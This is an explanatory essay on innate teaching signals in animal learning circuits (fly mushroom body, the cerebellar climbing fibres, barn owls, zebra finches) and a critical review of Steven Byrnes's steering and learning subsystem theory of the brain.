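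Robinson and Berridge argue that their finding contradicts prediction-error and temporal-difference models of desire. It does contradict models in which the error trains a single stored value. But the rats could still have used a prediction error to learn that the lever came before salt, since expecting the wrong taste is an error whether or not the taste is pleasant. A strong, hardwired taste signal would be suitable for training that prediction even when the rats hated the taste.

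The rats' earlier training with the sugar lever may have helped by teaching them that a lever can be worth nibbling. This would affect how they showed their interest in the salt lever more than what caused it, since they did not become more interested in the third lever.

In separate rats, the researchers measured Fos, a protein that marks recently active neurons. The salt lever and the new appetite together produced far more Fos in parts of the nucleus accumbens than the appetite alone. The combination also raised Fos in the midbrain area that contains dopamine neurons. Fos builds up over many minutes, so these measurements can't establish which region evaluated the salt and which responded to that evaluation.

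## Anatomy and other species: how much of the teacher is innate

The rats' sudden interest in the salt lever suggests that some judgements about outcomes are innate. To find out how a brain comes to have them, researchers have to trace a teacher's wiring and watch how it develops, because behaviour alone isn't enough. "Hardwired" can mean that the genome fixes where a teaching neuron's axon goes, what makes the neuron fire, or what counts as the right output.

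### The fruit fly's mushroom body

The most complete wiring diagram of a teacher and its learner comes from the fruit fly *Drosophila*. Each side of the fly's brain has a mushroom body, the main site where it learns what smells mean. *The connectome of the adult Drosophila mushroom body provides insights into function* (Li, Lindsey and colleagues, 2020) maps the mushroom body's connections synapse by synapse and describes its layout as strikingly similar to that of the cerebellum.

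In the fly, about 2,000 Kenyon cells take the place of granule cells. Each receives input from about six of the neurons that carry odour signals and fires only when several of those inputs are active at once, so each odour activates a small share of the Kenyon cells. Their axons run side by side past the dendrites of output neurons, which make the fly more likely to approach or avoid an odour.

Dopamine neurons supply the teaching signal. Their axons and the output neurons' dendrites divide the bundle of Kenyon cell axons into 15 compartments. *The neuronal architecture of the mushroom body* reports 20 types of these dopamine neurons, each reaching one compartment or at most two. One cluster responds mainly to punishment and another mainly to reward. Dopamine arriving in a compartment usually weakens the synapses that active Kenyon cells make there. A shock paired with an odour therefore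 weakens the odour's ability to activate neurons that promote approach, while sugar weakens its ability to activate neurons that promote avoidance.

A dopamine neuron with such a narrow target can correct one output without changing the others, which is why Byrnes uses the fly as an example of supervised learning with dopamine.

Genes seem to determine most of the layout. Li and colleagues compared three compartments with an earlier reconstruction from a fly of the other sex and found the same overall organisation. Researchers can also breed flies in which a single type of dopamine neuron makes a light-sensitive protein. This works only because that type has the same genetic signature in every fly. The context signals are less orderly. In 2013 Sophie Caron and colleagues reported that Kenyon cells combine odour inputs largely at random, although Li and colleagues found more structure in the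 inputs than that result suggests.

### Light in place of punishment

Aso and Rubin (2016), in *Dopaminergic neurons write and update memories with cell-type-specific rules*, tested whether dopamine neurons can teach flies without any real punishment or reward. They exposed flies to an odour for a minute while thirty one-second flashes of red light activated one type of dopamine neuron from the punishment cluster. When the flies could later choose between this odour and another, they avoided the one paired with the light. Flies that lacked either half of the genetic system for activating the neurons showed no significant preference.

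The effect depended on timing. Flashes that came within 30 seconds of the start of a ten-second odour made the flies avoid it. Flashes that came 20 to 60 seconds before the odour made them approach it, presumably because such an odour would normally mean a punishment was over. Activating the same neurons again a few minutes after training, with no odour present, almost completely removed the avoidance.

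Other types of dopamine neuron produced different results. The type that produced the strongest immediate memory produced no four-day memory, even after ten spaced sessions. Another type had no significant effect after one session but produced a four-day memory after ten. The genome therefore seems to influence how quickly each compartment learns and forgets, as well as which teacher it has. However, these experiments used stronger and more uniform activity than a fly would normally experience, and in three of the six cases the researchers had to activate two types of neuron together to get a robust memory.

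Fly larvae have a smaller version of the circuit, with only eight dopamine neurons reaching the mushroom body. *Four individually identified paired dopamine neurons signal taste punishment in larval Drosophila* found that activating either of two such neurons can replace punishment, and that one of the two is especially important for learning about salt. But *Individual dopaminergic neurons induce unique, yet overlapping combinations of behavioural modulations* found that activating any one of several neurons both created a memory and immediately made larvae bend more and crawl more slowly. Some of the learning could therefore come from the change in movement, a possibility that Silva and colleagues had to exclude when they stimulated climbing fibres in mice.

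The route from the body to these teachers can be very short. *Distributed control circuits across a brain-and-cord connectome* describes pain-sensing neurons in the fly's legs that send axons directly to the brain, where they could excite at least two types of punishment neuron. If those connections work as they appear to, little that the fly has learned could alter the signal before it reaches the punishment neurons.

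### Feedback from learner to teacher

The same wiring diagrams also show many connections in the opposite direction. Li and colleagues found that output neurons connect directly to all five dopamine neurons in the punishment cluster and to 99 of the 150 in the reward cluster. Learned information can therefore reach most of these teachers through fixed connections.

The mixture varies even within one compartment. *Input Connectivity Reveals Additional Heterogeneity of Dopaminergic Reinforcement in Drosophila* sorted the 20 dopamine neurons of one compartment into five subtypes. Only one subtype receives direct feedback from the compartment's output neurons, and flies need this subtype to revise old memories. Others appear to receive taste signals, and different neurons in the compartment teach the fly about sugar. In *Dopaminergic mechanism underlying reward-encoding of punishment omission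 during reversal learning in Drosophila*, McCurdy, Sareen and colleagues (2021) studied another effect of learning on the teacher, in which reward neurons become active when a punishment the fly has learned to expect doesn't come.

Bennett, Philippides and Nowotny (2021), in *Learning with reinforcement prediction errors*, modelled how such feedback could turn an outcome signal into a prediction error. In their simpler model, sugar excites the reward neurons, and so do the output neurons that promote avoidance. Synapses onto those output neurons weaken when the reward neurons fire above a set level and strengthen when they fire below it. Suppose that level is 1, and ignore a smaller direct input from the Kenyon cells:

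| Trial | Excitation from sugar | Excitation from avoidance neurons | Dopamine firing | Change in synapses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New odour alone | 0 | 1 | 1 | None |
| New odour, sugar | 1 | 1 | 2 | Weaken |
| Learned odour, sugar | 1 | 0 | 1 | None |
| Learned odour alone | 0 | 0 | 0 | Strengthen |
| Learned odour, double sugar | 2 | 0 | 2 | None possible |

As the fly learns, the odour excites the avoidance neurons less, so they excite the reward neurons less. The response to expected sugar falls even though the sugar's own contribution stays the same. The last row shows a weakness. A synapse that has fallen to zero can't weaken further, so this fly could not learn that one odour predicts twice as much sugar as another. Bennett and colleagues removed the limit in a second model, but they had to add inhibitory connections and a learning rule that experiments have not established.

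They compared both models with 439 behavioural experiments, including controls, in which researchers had activated or silenced parts of the circuit. The predicted and observed effects correlated at 0.68 for the first model and 0.65 for the second, so the behavioural data fit both about equally well. There is also little direct evidence that fly dopamine neurons signal prediction error. In one experiment, their responses to the outcome declined during training, but the decline was about as large when the odour and outcome came 90 seconds apart. Insects often show only weak blocking, though the models can explain this if two odours together activate different Kenyon cells than each does alone. Webb (2024), in *Beyond prediction error*, considers the mushroom body's learning rule an open question and warns against assuming that its main function is to reduce prediction error.

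Jiang and Litwin-Kumar (2021), in *Models of heterogeneous dopamine signaling in an insect learning and memory center*, built networks of 20 output neurons, 20 dopamine neurons and 60 feedback neurons without making this assumption. They used an optimisation procedure, standing in for evolution and development, to adjust the connections among these neurons until the networks could learn well. They then froze these connections, so that only the synapses from the Kenyon cells could change, and gave the networks new odours.

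Networks with or without feedback could learn that an odour meant reward, but only those with feedback could learn to extinguish that association or pass it on to a second odour. In the networks with feedback, individual dopamine neurons responded to a mixture of things, but the strongest pattern across the whole group resembled a reward prediction error, which nobody had built in. The models show that connections can be entirely fixed while the signals they carry depend heavily on learning, so finding that a teacher's wiring is innate does not establish how much of its signal is.

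### Learned cues as teachers

Under the temporal-difference rule, a learned cue can reinforce learning about a new one. Pavlov saw this in dogs, and psychologists call it second-order conditioning. Yamada, Bushey and colleagues traced a circuit for it in flies in *Hierarchical architecture of dopaminergic circuits enables second-order conditioning in Drosophila* (2023).

They first paired an odour with sugar for five minutes. A day later, they gave the flies 20 seconds of a second odour followed by 10 seconds of the first, without sugar, and repeated this five times. The flies came to prefer the second odour to a control odour, although it had never come with sugar.

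The teacher in this case was mainly a memory in the compartment that stores long-lasting associations with food. After the first stage of training, the sugar-paired odour strongly excited an interneuron connected to that compartment. The interneuron then caused dopamine release in other compartments, which learned about the second odour. The flies needed this interneuron for second-order conditioning.

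The second-order memory was gone within a day, and with more training it peaked at the third session and then declined. It didn't decline when the researchers kept activating the flies' sugar-sensing neurons after the first odour. A learned cue can evidently teach for a while because of an earlier reward, but it loses that ability if the reward never comes back. The red light that taught the pigeons also got its ability to teach from an earlier reward.

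### The map from the olive to the cerebellum

In mammals, the olive's connections are some of the best evidence for a fixed teacher. Each small part of the olive sends climbing fibres to a narrow strip of Purkinje cells running from the front of the cerebellum towards the back, and the inhibitory loop through the cerebellar nuclei returns to the same part of the olive.

The broad map forms before the animal can have learned anything useful from it. In rats and mice, climbing fibres reach the cerebellum before birth and soon sort into strips that line up with bands of Purkinje cells expressing different genes. In 2002 Nishida, Flanagan and Nakamoto tested the role of chemical labels in chick embryos by using a virus to make patches of the cerebellum produce ephrin-A2, a surface molecule that repels some growing axons. Sensitive olive axons stayed out of these patches, which disturbed the map,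 while less sensitive ones grew in.

The finer wiring depends on neural activity. A newborn rodent's Purkinje cell has several climbing fibres, and over about three weeks it loses all but one. If drugs or mutations disturb activity in the circuit during this period, many cells keep extra fibres. Young neurons also fire without any outside stimulus, so this dependence on activity is not strong evidence of learning.

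Some reflexes are partly learned. Young rats that feel heat on one side of the tail often flick it the wrong way at first. In 2003 Per Petersson, Jens Schouenborg and colleagues altered the touch signals that young rats received when their tails twitched during sleep, and this changed the direction of the reflex as they had predicted. So if a reflex trains a predictor, as in feedback-error learning, part of what the predictor learns may come from the animal's earlier twitches. Because every healthy pup twitches, nearly all develop the same reflex, and in adults it looks as if the genome had specified it completely.

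### Barn owls and displaced vision

A barn owl uses the difference in a sound's arrival time at its two ears to work out how far left or right the sound is. The genome can't specify this relation exactly, because the time difference grows as the owl's head grows. Eric Knudsen and colleagues found that vision calibrates the relation.

Researchers fitted young owls with prisms that shifted everything the owls saw to one side, by 23 degrees in many of the experiments. After some weeks, the owls turned to one side of a sound's source when they had only their hearing to guide them. In the optic tectum, a part of the midbrain where maps of sight and sound overlap, neurons had shifted their responses to sound to match the displaced view. The teaching signal from vision had made the owls' previously accurate hearing less accurate.

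Owls that grew up blind still developed a map of sound, but parts of it were stretched or even upside down. So the genome and hearing alone can produce a rough map, which vision then refines. In 2002 Peter Hyde and Knudsen destroyed part of the tectum in young owls wearing prisms, and the corresponding part of the sound map in a lower auditory nucleus no longer adjusted. The teaching signal apparently passes through the tectum.

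The rule that sound has to agree with sight is fixed here, but what the owl learns from it depends on what the owl sees, even when that visual information is false. Adult owls adjusted much less to the same prisms than young owls did, although they did better when the experimenters increased the displacement in small steps.

### Songs learned from a tutor

Young male zebra finches memorise an adult tutor's song, usually by about 35 days of age, and use it as the standard for their own, practising for weeks until the two songs are similar. In *Dopamine neurons encode performance error in singing birds*, Gadagkar, Puzerey and colleagues (2016) recorded from 125 neurons in the dopamine area of the midbrain while 26 adult finches sang. On a little under half of the renditions, a computer played a 50-millisecond sound over one syllable, so that the bird seemed to hear itself make a mistake.

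In 17 of the neurons, firing dropped by an average of 75% shortly after the distortion. When the distortion did not come, the same neurons fired more than usual at the moment it would have occurred. These 17 neurons included 13 of the 14 that the researchers identified as projecting to Area X, a part of the basal ganglia that birds need to learn song.

The distortion counted as an error only while the bird was singing. When silent birds heard recordings of their own song with and without the distortion, the neurons responded to both in the same way. This suggests that the neurons weren't simply responding to a noise the birds disliked.

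The neurons' firing also depended on recent practice. In ten birds, the computer distorted one syllable about half the time and another about a fifth of the time. An undistorted version raised firing by 67% for the first syllable but by only 22% for the second, because the bird had less reason to expect the first to sound clean. The Simons Foundation's *How Practice Makes Perfect* (2017) explains that the bird seems to compare its song both with its goal and with how well it has been singing lately.

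These adults had already learned their songs, so the experiment did not test whether dopamine guides the original copying. Kasdin, Duffy and colleagues (2025), in *Natural behaviour is learned through dopamine-mediated reinforcement*, measured dopamine in Area X in six young males from 61 to 100 days of age, without distorting any sounds. For each of 25 syllables, dopamine was higher after renditions that were closer to the bird's eventual adult song than its last 11 had been on average, and lower after renditions that were further away. Over the next few hundred renditions, the song tended to shift toward the versions that had been followed by more dopamine.

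Measuring a young bird's progress against its own later song is slightly circular, because any signal that shapes a song will tend to match how it turns out. Kasdin and colleagues therefore also looked at sounds the young birds were adding from the tutor's song, and found more dopamine after versions that contained those sounds.

*Correctness is its own reward* (Gong, Duarte and colleagues, 2025) proposes how a memory of a tutor's song could teach a young bird to sing. In the model, the bird's auditory circuit learns to cancel its response to the tutor's song, using timing signals from the areas that will later control singing. When the bird sings, the circuit also cancels its response to an accurate copy, but a mistake leaves some activity, which serves as the error signal. A simulated learner trained on this signal could reproduce real finch songs, and the version of the model that changed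 its inhibitory connections best matched recordings from adult birds.

In 2016 Makoto Araki and colleagues reported that zebra finches raised by Bengalese finches learned their foster parents' syllables but sang them with the silent gaps typical of zebra finches. The researchers also found neurons in the auditory cortex that respond to these gaps, and foster rearing did not change the timing these neurons responded to most strongly. So the genome seems to supply a rhythm that helps a young bird recognise its own species, but the bird has to learn the syllables.

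### From moving objects to hands and gaze

An innate teacher can also be much simpler than what it teaches. In *From simple innate biases to complex visual concepts* (2012), Shimon Ullman, Daniel Harari and Nimrod Dorfman showed this with a computer model of how babies might learn to recognise hands. Hands are hard to recognise because they change shape so much, and nobody labels them for a baby.

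The model started with a detector for what the researchers call mover events, in which something moving touches something still and the still object then moves or changes. The detector contained no description of a hand, but in videos of people handling objects, the thing that causes such an event is usually a hand. The model could therefore use each event as a training example:

1. It learned what the moving region looked like.
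2. It learned where such regions usually are in relation to the rest of the body.
3. It used appearance and position to find further examples of each other, until it could recognise hands that were not moving anything.

Mover events then helped the model learn where people are looking. People usually look at an object as they take hold of it, so the direction from the face to the point of contact is a fairly good label for gaze direction. The model used these labels to learn to estimate gaze direction from the image of the face. Mover events worked better as a teaching signal than the other cues the researchers tried.

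Babies respond to events of this kind in their first months, so the idea is plausible, but a simulation can't show that they learn about hands this way. What the model learns also depends on its surroundings. In a home where machines picked everything up, the same detector would have trained it to recognise machines instead of hands.

### Fixed, adjusted and learned teachers

The evidence supports different answers for different parts of each teacher:

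| Teacher | Route to the learner | What activates it | What counts as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climbing fibres, after an air puff | Fixed in outline, refined by activity | Input from the cornea, reduced by learned expectation | Fixed |
| Fly dopamine neurons, after pain or sugar | Largely fixed | Input from the senses and feedback from the learner | Largely fixed |
| Barn owl's visual map | Probably fixed in outline | Whatever the owl sees | Fixed rule, with content from experience |
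| Finch dopamine neurons, during song | Probably fixed | Mismatch between the song and its standard | Mostly learned from a tutor, within innate limits |
| A learned odour, for a second odour | Largely fixed | The fly's memory of the first odour | Borrowed from an earlier reward |

The teaching signal's route is the most consistently innate part, at least in outline. The evidence for a fixed standard is strongest for bodily events such as pain, the taste of sugar or air on the cornea, which have meant much the same thing for many generations. The genome seems to supply a way of finding the standard, rather than the standard itself, when the right answer depends on the size of an owl's head or the song of a particular father.

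Confidence in these answers also varies. Researchers have mapped the fly's circuit almost completely and have manipulated how the olive's connections develop, but they know much less about how the inputs to mammalian dopamine neurons form. In the finch, nobody has yet traced the whole path from the memory of the tutor to the dopamine neurons.

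## A theory of the whole brain: steering and learning subsystems

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who moved into AI safety research, proposes that most of the brain works like the teacher-learner pairs in the experiments on blinking, nausea and flies' responses to odours. He first published the theory in 2022 as a series of posts, which he has since revised several times and issued as a preprint, *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety*. He presents the neuroscience as his current view, not a consensus, but the theory is specific enough to compare with the experiments.

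### Two subsystems

In *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 2. “Learning from scratch” in the brain*, Byrnes divides the brain into two subsystems. The Learning Subsystem contains the parts that "learn from scratch", meaning that their outputs are useful no more often than chance until the animal has learned something. He places the cortex, hippocampus, striatum, amygdala and cerebellum in this subsystem, which makes up over 90% of the human brain by volume. The Steering Subsystem is the rest, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem.

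Learning from scratch does not mean starting as a blank slate, because the genome still supplies the learning rules, the large-scale wiring and the speed at which each region learns. Byrnes compares the cortex to a memory system, which is innate but useless until it stores some memories.

The Steering Subsystem also changes with experience, but Byrnes thinks that only a few quantities in it can change. In the mouse hypothalamus, winning fights strengthens a connection that makes the mouse more aggressive, so the connection's strength is in effect a count of wins. He thinks the alignment of sight and sound in the midbrain is similarly simple, and guesses that it might involve about eight adjustable numbers. The barn owl experiments suggest many more, which is a lot for a region that the theory treats as mostly fixed. Damage to one part of the owls' tectum stopped only the matching part of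 the sound map from adjusting.

### Why the genome cannot wire a reflex to a learned concept

A mouse runs away when a dark shape expands overhead, because the shape may be a bird. As Byrnes explains in *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 3. Two subsystems*, the genome can wire this reflex through the superior colliculus, a visual area in the midbrain that doesn't learn from scratch. The genome couldn't use the visual cortex as the detector. Some cortical neurons may come to respond to expanding dark shapes, but which ones do depends on what the mouse has seen, so the genome can't specify in advance where the axons should grow.

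Byrnes therefore thinks an animal needs two systems for each sense. Vision has the visual cortex and the superior colliculus, and taste has an area of cortex and a nucleus in the brainstem. In flies, odour signals go to both the mushroom body and the lateral horn, which doesn't need to learn.

The address problem is worst for concepts that no ancestor had. In Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*, Adam Marblestone, who works on neuroscience and AI, imagines making a mistake in front of a scientist he admires. The capacity for shame is presumably innate, but the genome can't contain a reference to "scientist", so something has to connect shame to that learned concept.

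The genome is also too small to specify all of the brain's wiring. In *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues (2024) estimate that specifying every connection in a human brain might take 10¹⁵ bits. The genome has about three billion letters at two bits each, less than 1/100,000 of that amount. But even an unlimited genome could not specify in advance where in the brain a concept will end up if that depends on experience.

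### Thought assessors

Byrnes's solution starts from the response instead of the concept. A hardwired circuit can't find "scientist" in the cortex, but it can register that the tongue has just tasted sugar or that the eyes have filled with tears. Suppose each such event has its own predictor, with inputs from a large number of cortical neurons:

1. The event happens, and the hardwired circuit sends a training signal to its predictor.
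2. Connections from cortical neurons that were active just beforehand grow stronger.
3. Later, a thought or a sight activates the same cortical neurons, and the predictor fires.
4. Its output goes to the hardwired circuits that deal with that kind of event.

The genome can wire the first and last steps, because both ends of those connections have fixed addresses. Learning fills in the middle.

Byrnes calls these predictors thought assessors and supposes that there are hundreds or thousands of them. Their context signals include plans, memories and imagined scenes as well as sensations. Together they turn any thought into the same short list of forecasts, as in this table of invented figures:

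| Thought | Sweet taste | Pain | Racing heart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unwrapping a chocolate | 0.9 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| Sitting down in the dentist's chair | 0.0 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| Looking up a train | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 |

A person can think an unlimited number of thoughts, so the table could have any number of rows, but the columns are the same for everyone. A hardwired rule about pain needs only the pain column, so it works equally well whether the thought is about a dentist or a wasp.

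According to Asterisk, Byrnes's best-developed example is laughter. He thinks a circuit in the hypothalamus triggers laughter when there are slight signs of danger but the animal is otherwise safe, as in tickling. A predictor trained on those occasions could gradually learn to respond to more abstract ones, such as a joke about an awkward dinner.

He places most thought assessors in the striatum and related structures, including part of the amygdala, with dopamine neurons carrying the training signals. If he is right, the central amygdala should contain dozens of small groups of neurons, each tied by the genome to one bodily response, such as goosebumps. He admits that he doesn't have very solid evidence for or against this.

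### Building a long-term predictor

The short-term predictors described so far need a target within a fraction of a second, but a useful forecast of lunch has to come minutes ahead. Byrnes addresses this by adding a switch, which he illustrates with digestive enzymes. The predictor outputs a proposed amount of enzyme to make, and a hardwired circuit then works in one of two modes.

In *defer-to-predictor mode*, the body makes the proposed amount, and that amount goes back to the predictor as its target. In *override mode*, the hardwired circuit sets the amount, which then becomes the predictor's target. The circuit might start full production because food has arrived and there are no enzymes, or stop production that has continued for a long time without food.

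Suppose the predictor learns by the Widrow–Hoff rule, in proportion to the gap between target and output. In defer-to-predictor mode the target is the predictor's own output, so there is no gap and it learns nothing while the context stays the same. It could be stuck on any value, right or wrong, until an override supplies a different target.

Suppose the circuit overrides the predictor 40 times in the same context, in mixed order, with a target of 1 on 30 occasions and 0 on the other 10. The output settles where the upward and downward corrections cancel:

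| Output | Upward corrections (30 × gap to 1) | Downward corrections (10 × gap to 0) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 15 | 5 | Rises |
| 0.75 | 7.5 | 7.5 | Stays |
| 0.90 | 3 | 9 | Falls |

If the learning steps are small and this mixture of overrides continues, the output will hover near 0.75, the average of the overrides. Time spent in defer-to-predictor mode doesn't change this. In the 2024 version of *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 5. The “long-term predictor”, and TD learning*, Byrnes wrote that upward and downward overrides should become about equally frequent. In this example, upward overrides stay three times as common. His later revision instead says the overrides average out to zero, which is correct if it refers to the size of the corrections.

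The figure of 0.75 also depends on the overrides coming regardless of what the predictor does. In the enzyme example, however, the circuit triggers an upward override only when there is too little enzyme. These overrides stop once the predictor is doing well enough, so the final level depends on how large a shortage is needed to trigger one.

When the context changes, the predictor can learn without an override, through temporal-difference learning. Suppose the forecast of food is 0.2 while you wait for a bus and 0.8 once you see the restaurant. The new output becomes the target for the output a moment earlier, so value passes back step by step and the wait at the bus stop gains some too.

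At 0.3 seconds a step, that transfer would take almost nine million steps to cover a month, yet people plan holidays a month ahead. Byrnes replies that the idea "I'm getting lunch" is active on the bus and still active at the first bite. If the predictor learns to respond to that idea, one lunch can be enough training. This can't be the brain's only method, though, because in the mice that learned to avoid a flavour, the flavour neurons had gone quiet before the illness began.

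Byrnes finds a possible case of an override in a story told by the psychiatrist David Burns. As a schoolboy with a fear of heights, Burns stood terrified at the top of a 12-foot ladder for about 15 minutes, until the fear suddenly went away and didn't come back. On Byrnes's reading, the view from the ladder stayed the same, so the predictor kept producing a fear signal until a hardwired circuit overrode it because nothing bad had happened, and that override retrained the predictor. In the 2024 version, he concedes that this may look like speculation on top of speculation. Extinguished fear also often returns after a rest or in a new place. The model can allow for this because its context signals include time and place, but the ladder story makes the retraining look more complete than it usually is.

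### The next outcome or the total

A predictor with this switch forecasts the next override, however far off it is. Textbook reinforcement learning adds where Byrnes switches: the target is the current reward *plus* the next forecast, so the learner predicts the total of all future rewards. With two successive rewards of 1 and no discounting for delay, the two versions give:

| Moment | Switch version | Summation version |
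|---|---|---|
| Before the first reward | 1 | 2 |
| Between the rewards | 1 | 1 |
| After the second reward | Whatever comes next | 0, if nothing more comes |

A third reward would raise the first forecast to 3 in the summation version but leave it at 1 in the switch version. This looks like a serious weakness of the switch version, because an animal guided by it alone would have no reason to prefer a tree with two figs to a tree with one.

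Byrnes argues for the switch mainly from introspection. A stubbed toe that hurts for 40 seconds doesn't seem twice as bad afterwards as one that hurts for 20. He adds that people can weigh later consequences by thinking about them explicitly, and presumably an animal that could picture both figs at once might prefer that tree. He expects the brain to use something between the two versions, but much closer to the switch. The classic dopamine recordings can't distinguish the versions, because they used a single reward per trial, and both versions give the same forecast in that case.

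### Valence

One of the forecasts is what Byrnes calls *valence*, a signal of how good the current thought is, all things considered. When the cortex produces a thought, such as a plan or a memory, the thought persists and can control behaviour if its valence is positive, but if its valence is negative, the cortex drops it and produces another.

Suppose you are cold and think of the sweater upstairs. Nothing good happens during the half minute it takes to climb the stairs, but a predictor in the striatum estimates that the plan is good. The hardwired circuits defer to that estimate, so you keep climbing. Once the sweater is on, warmth makes those circuits override the estimate with a real positive value, which trains the predictor for next time. Valence is therefore sometimes like a reward and sometimes like a value function. The circuits switch between deferring and overriding separately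 for each prediction, so they can defer on valence while overriding on goosebumps.

In this theory, an animal compares plans largely by thinking of them one after another. Johnson and Redish found some support for this in 2007, when they recorded from the hippocampus of rats at a fork in a maze. Before the rat moved, the activity represented positions ahead of it, first down one arm and then down the other.

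But consecutive thoughts can also be unrelated. If a phone alarm interrupts you while you are solving an equation, the alarm's unpleasantness has nothing to do with the mathematics. Byrnes therefore adds a mechanism that briefly turns learning off, which he suggests depends on a pause in certain striatal neurons.

Byrnes also makes the much broader claim that every human desire, including the desire for justice, comes directly or indirectly from the Steering Subsystem. He argues in *New version of Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety* that if MuZero, a game-playing program, always received zero reward, it would act at random forever and never start fighting for justice. This is a good argument that desires have to start from something unlearned, but it is little help in predicting which desires will develop. For example, a finch may have an innate drive to copy a tutor, but the song it ends up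 wanting to sing depends mostly on the tutor.

### Two experiments on changing needs

This theory can explain why the rats wanted the salt lever as soon as they needed salt. According to Byrnes, their valence predictor still predicted a negative valence, and a separate predictor forecast the taste of salt, as before. A hardwired rule combined this forecast with the signal that the body needed sodium and overrode the negative prediction with a positive valence, so neither predictor had to learn anything new.

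Rats don't always adjust so quickly. Anthony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine trained hungry rats to press a lever for sugar water and pull a chain for food pellets. They then made the rats thirsty instead of hungry and tested them with the lever and chain disconnected. The rats did not favour the lever unless they had previously drunk sugar water while thirsty.

Byrnes suggests that forecasts of bodily events reach only a few seconds ahead, while valence reaches much further. The salt lever was out for eight seconds, and the salt water came just as the lever withdrew. In the other experiment, the rats had to press the lever, walk over to a dispenser and push open a flap. A detail from an earlier study by Balleine fits this idea. Rats that had trained hungry and were now full kept pressing the lever but did not go through the flap, so their lack of hunger affected only the last step.

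Byrnes proposed the difference in reach to explain this contrast, so the contrast is only weak evidence for it. He also offers a rival explanation of the salt result, that the rats may have been slightly short of salt occasionally while growing up and generalised from that. He says he can list several quite different explanations for many experiments of this type, all of which fit his theory.

### The cerebellum as a way to save time

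Byrnes thinks the cerebellum receives copies of many signals from elsewhere in the nervous system, learns to predict each one, and sends the same signal to the same place a fraction of a second early. This would compensate for slow nerves and slow processing in the cortex. His account of the cerebellum requires neither valence nor a switch. He estimates that a human cerebellum contains about 300,000 such predictors, by dividing its 15 million Purkinje cells by the roughly 50 cells per predictor found in mice.

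The idea is close to Miall and colleagues' Smith predictor and has the same advantage, an obvious source of ground truth.

The learned blink only partly fits Byrnes's idea that a predictor learns to copy a hardwired signal early. It comes before the reflex but is much slower, so its command isn't just an early copy of the reflex command. Silva's mice also learned from laser stimulation of climbing fibres that caused no blink, so there was no blink command to copy. Byrnes could reply that the laser imitated the signal the predictor normally copies, but that signal carries information about air on the cornea, while the cerebellum's output moves the eyelid. Feedback-error learning seems a better description.

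Byrnes has not run simulations of this proposal. The rest of his theory doesn't depend on it, since some people with no cerebellum live independently and hold down jobs.

### How well the evidence supports each part

| Part of the theory | Most relevant evidence | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed circuits train predictors over short delays | Stimulating and silencing climbing fibres | Strong |
| Many teachers each train their own predictor | Fly dopamine neurons, zones of the olive | Strong there, weak for the mammalian striatum |
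| Hardwired circuits act on learned forecasts | The salt lever, hunger neurons and food cues | Moderate |
| A switch chooses between deferring and overriding | Hunger neurons when food proves false | Suggestive |
| A single signal evaluates whole thoughts | Dopamine responses to reward | Weak |
| The cortex, striatum and cerebellum all learn from scratch | Newborn behaviour, random wiring | Disputed |

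The hunger neurons are the closest evidence for a switch, because their activity fell in anticipation of food but rose again if no meal followed. A circuit that accepted a forecast until signals from the body contradicted it would behave this way. But nobody has shown that the accepted forecast goes back to the predictor as its target, which a long-term predictor requires.

In the blink circuit, the drop in climbing-fibre firing when no air puff comes seems to be a teaching signal itself. A predictor in defer-to-predictor mode, by contrast, would learn nothing from the missing puff until an override came or a change of context lowered its forecast. So the blink circuit is good evidence for short-term predictors, but it isn't evidence for long-term ones.

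For the theory to hold in the mammalian striatum and amygdala, some dopamine neurons must signal something other than reward. In 2020, Verharen and colleagues described dopamine neurons that fire in bursts when unpleasant things happen. Byrnes identifies four of the five regions these neurons reach as sites of his thought assessors for bodily responses. The match is encouraging, but it depends on his own interpretation of what those regions do.

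Dopamine is also a poor stand-in for valence because some dopamine signals have little to do with reward. None of the recordings tested whether such a signal determines whether a thought is kept or discarded.

### Objections

Many evolutionary psychologists, including Steven Pinker, think evolution has given the cortex specialised structure for particular tasks. Others think evolution makes the cortex useful from the start, much as pretraining does for an AI model. Similarly, Mineault and colleagues view the genome as a compressed record of ancestral experience that gives rise to innate abilities and rich starting assumptions for learning.

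Byrnes has two main replies. First, the cortex looks broadly similar throughout, although its regions do jobs as different as vision and language. This makes sense if one learning method receives different inputs and training signals. Second, some layers of cells, such as the granule cells of the cerebellum, seem to mix their inputs at random on a small scale. Even genetically identical flies differ in the wiring of their Kenyon cells. A circuit that receives a random mixture can't be wired in advance to interpret it, so it has to learn.

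Neither reply rules out some useful wiring from birth. Some output neurons in the fly's mushroom body also receive inputs that don't appear to pass through the random layer, and Byrnes accepts that these inputs could let the neurons do slightly better than chance before any learning. He says this wouldn't change the larger theory, and he seems to be right, because the argument for thought assessors requires only that most concepts end up at unpredictable addresses, not that the cortex be useless at birth.

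Newborn animals are the obvious test of that stronger claim. One reader of Byrnes's posts pointed to the Virginia opossum, whose young climb into the pouch and find a teat after less than two weeks' gestation. That leaves little time for learning, and the behaviour seems too complex for a reflex. Byrnes answers that following a smell and turning at obstacles might be enough, and cites a 1982 report that infant rats without a cortex appear to suckle normally. Those rats still had a striatum and a cerebellum, so the report bears on only part of his claim.

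Evidence from human babies is ambiguous. Researchers have argued for decades over whether newborns imitate an adult who sticks out their tongue, because flashing lights and music produce the same response. By three months, a baby has been awake for about four million seconds, which is plenty of time to learn. But if Byrnes can attribute every early ability to the brainstem and every later one to learning, newborn behaviour can hardly count against his theory. Evidence against it would have to be an unlearned behaviour that clearly depended on the cortex.

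The theory also resembles Paul MacLean's "triune brain", in which an emotional brain and then a rational one were added on top of a reptilian one, but it doesn't divide the brain by age. Neuroscientists have abandoned MacLean's account, partly because the earliest vertebrates already had forerunners of all three layers, and Byrnes agrees that it is wrong. He thinks that both the steering and learning subsystems are at least as old as the vertebrates, and perhaps as old as our common ancestor with flies. He also groups the amygdala and striatum with the cortex as learners, while MacLean put them in the older layers. Byrnes originally counted the whole telencephalon as learning from scratch, but later excluded the pallidum, one of its deep structures.

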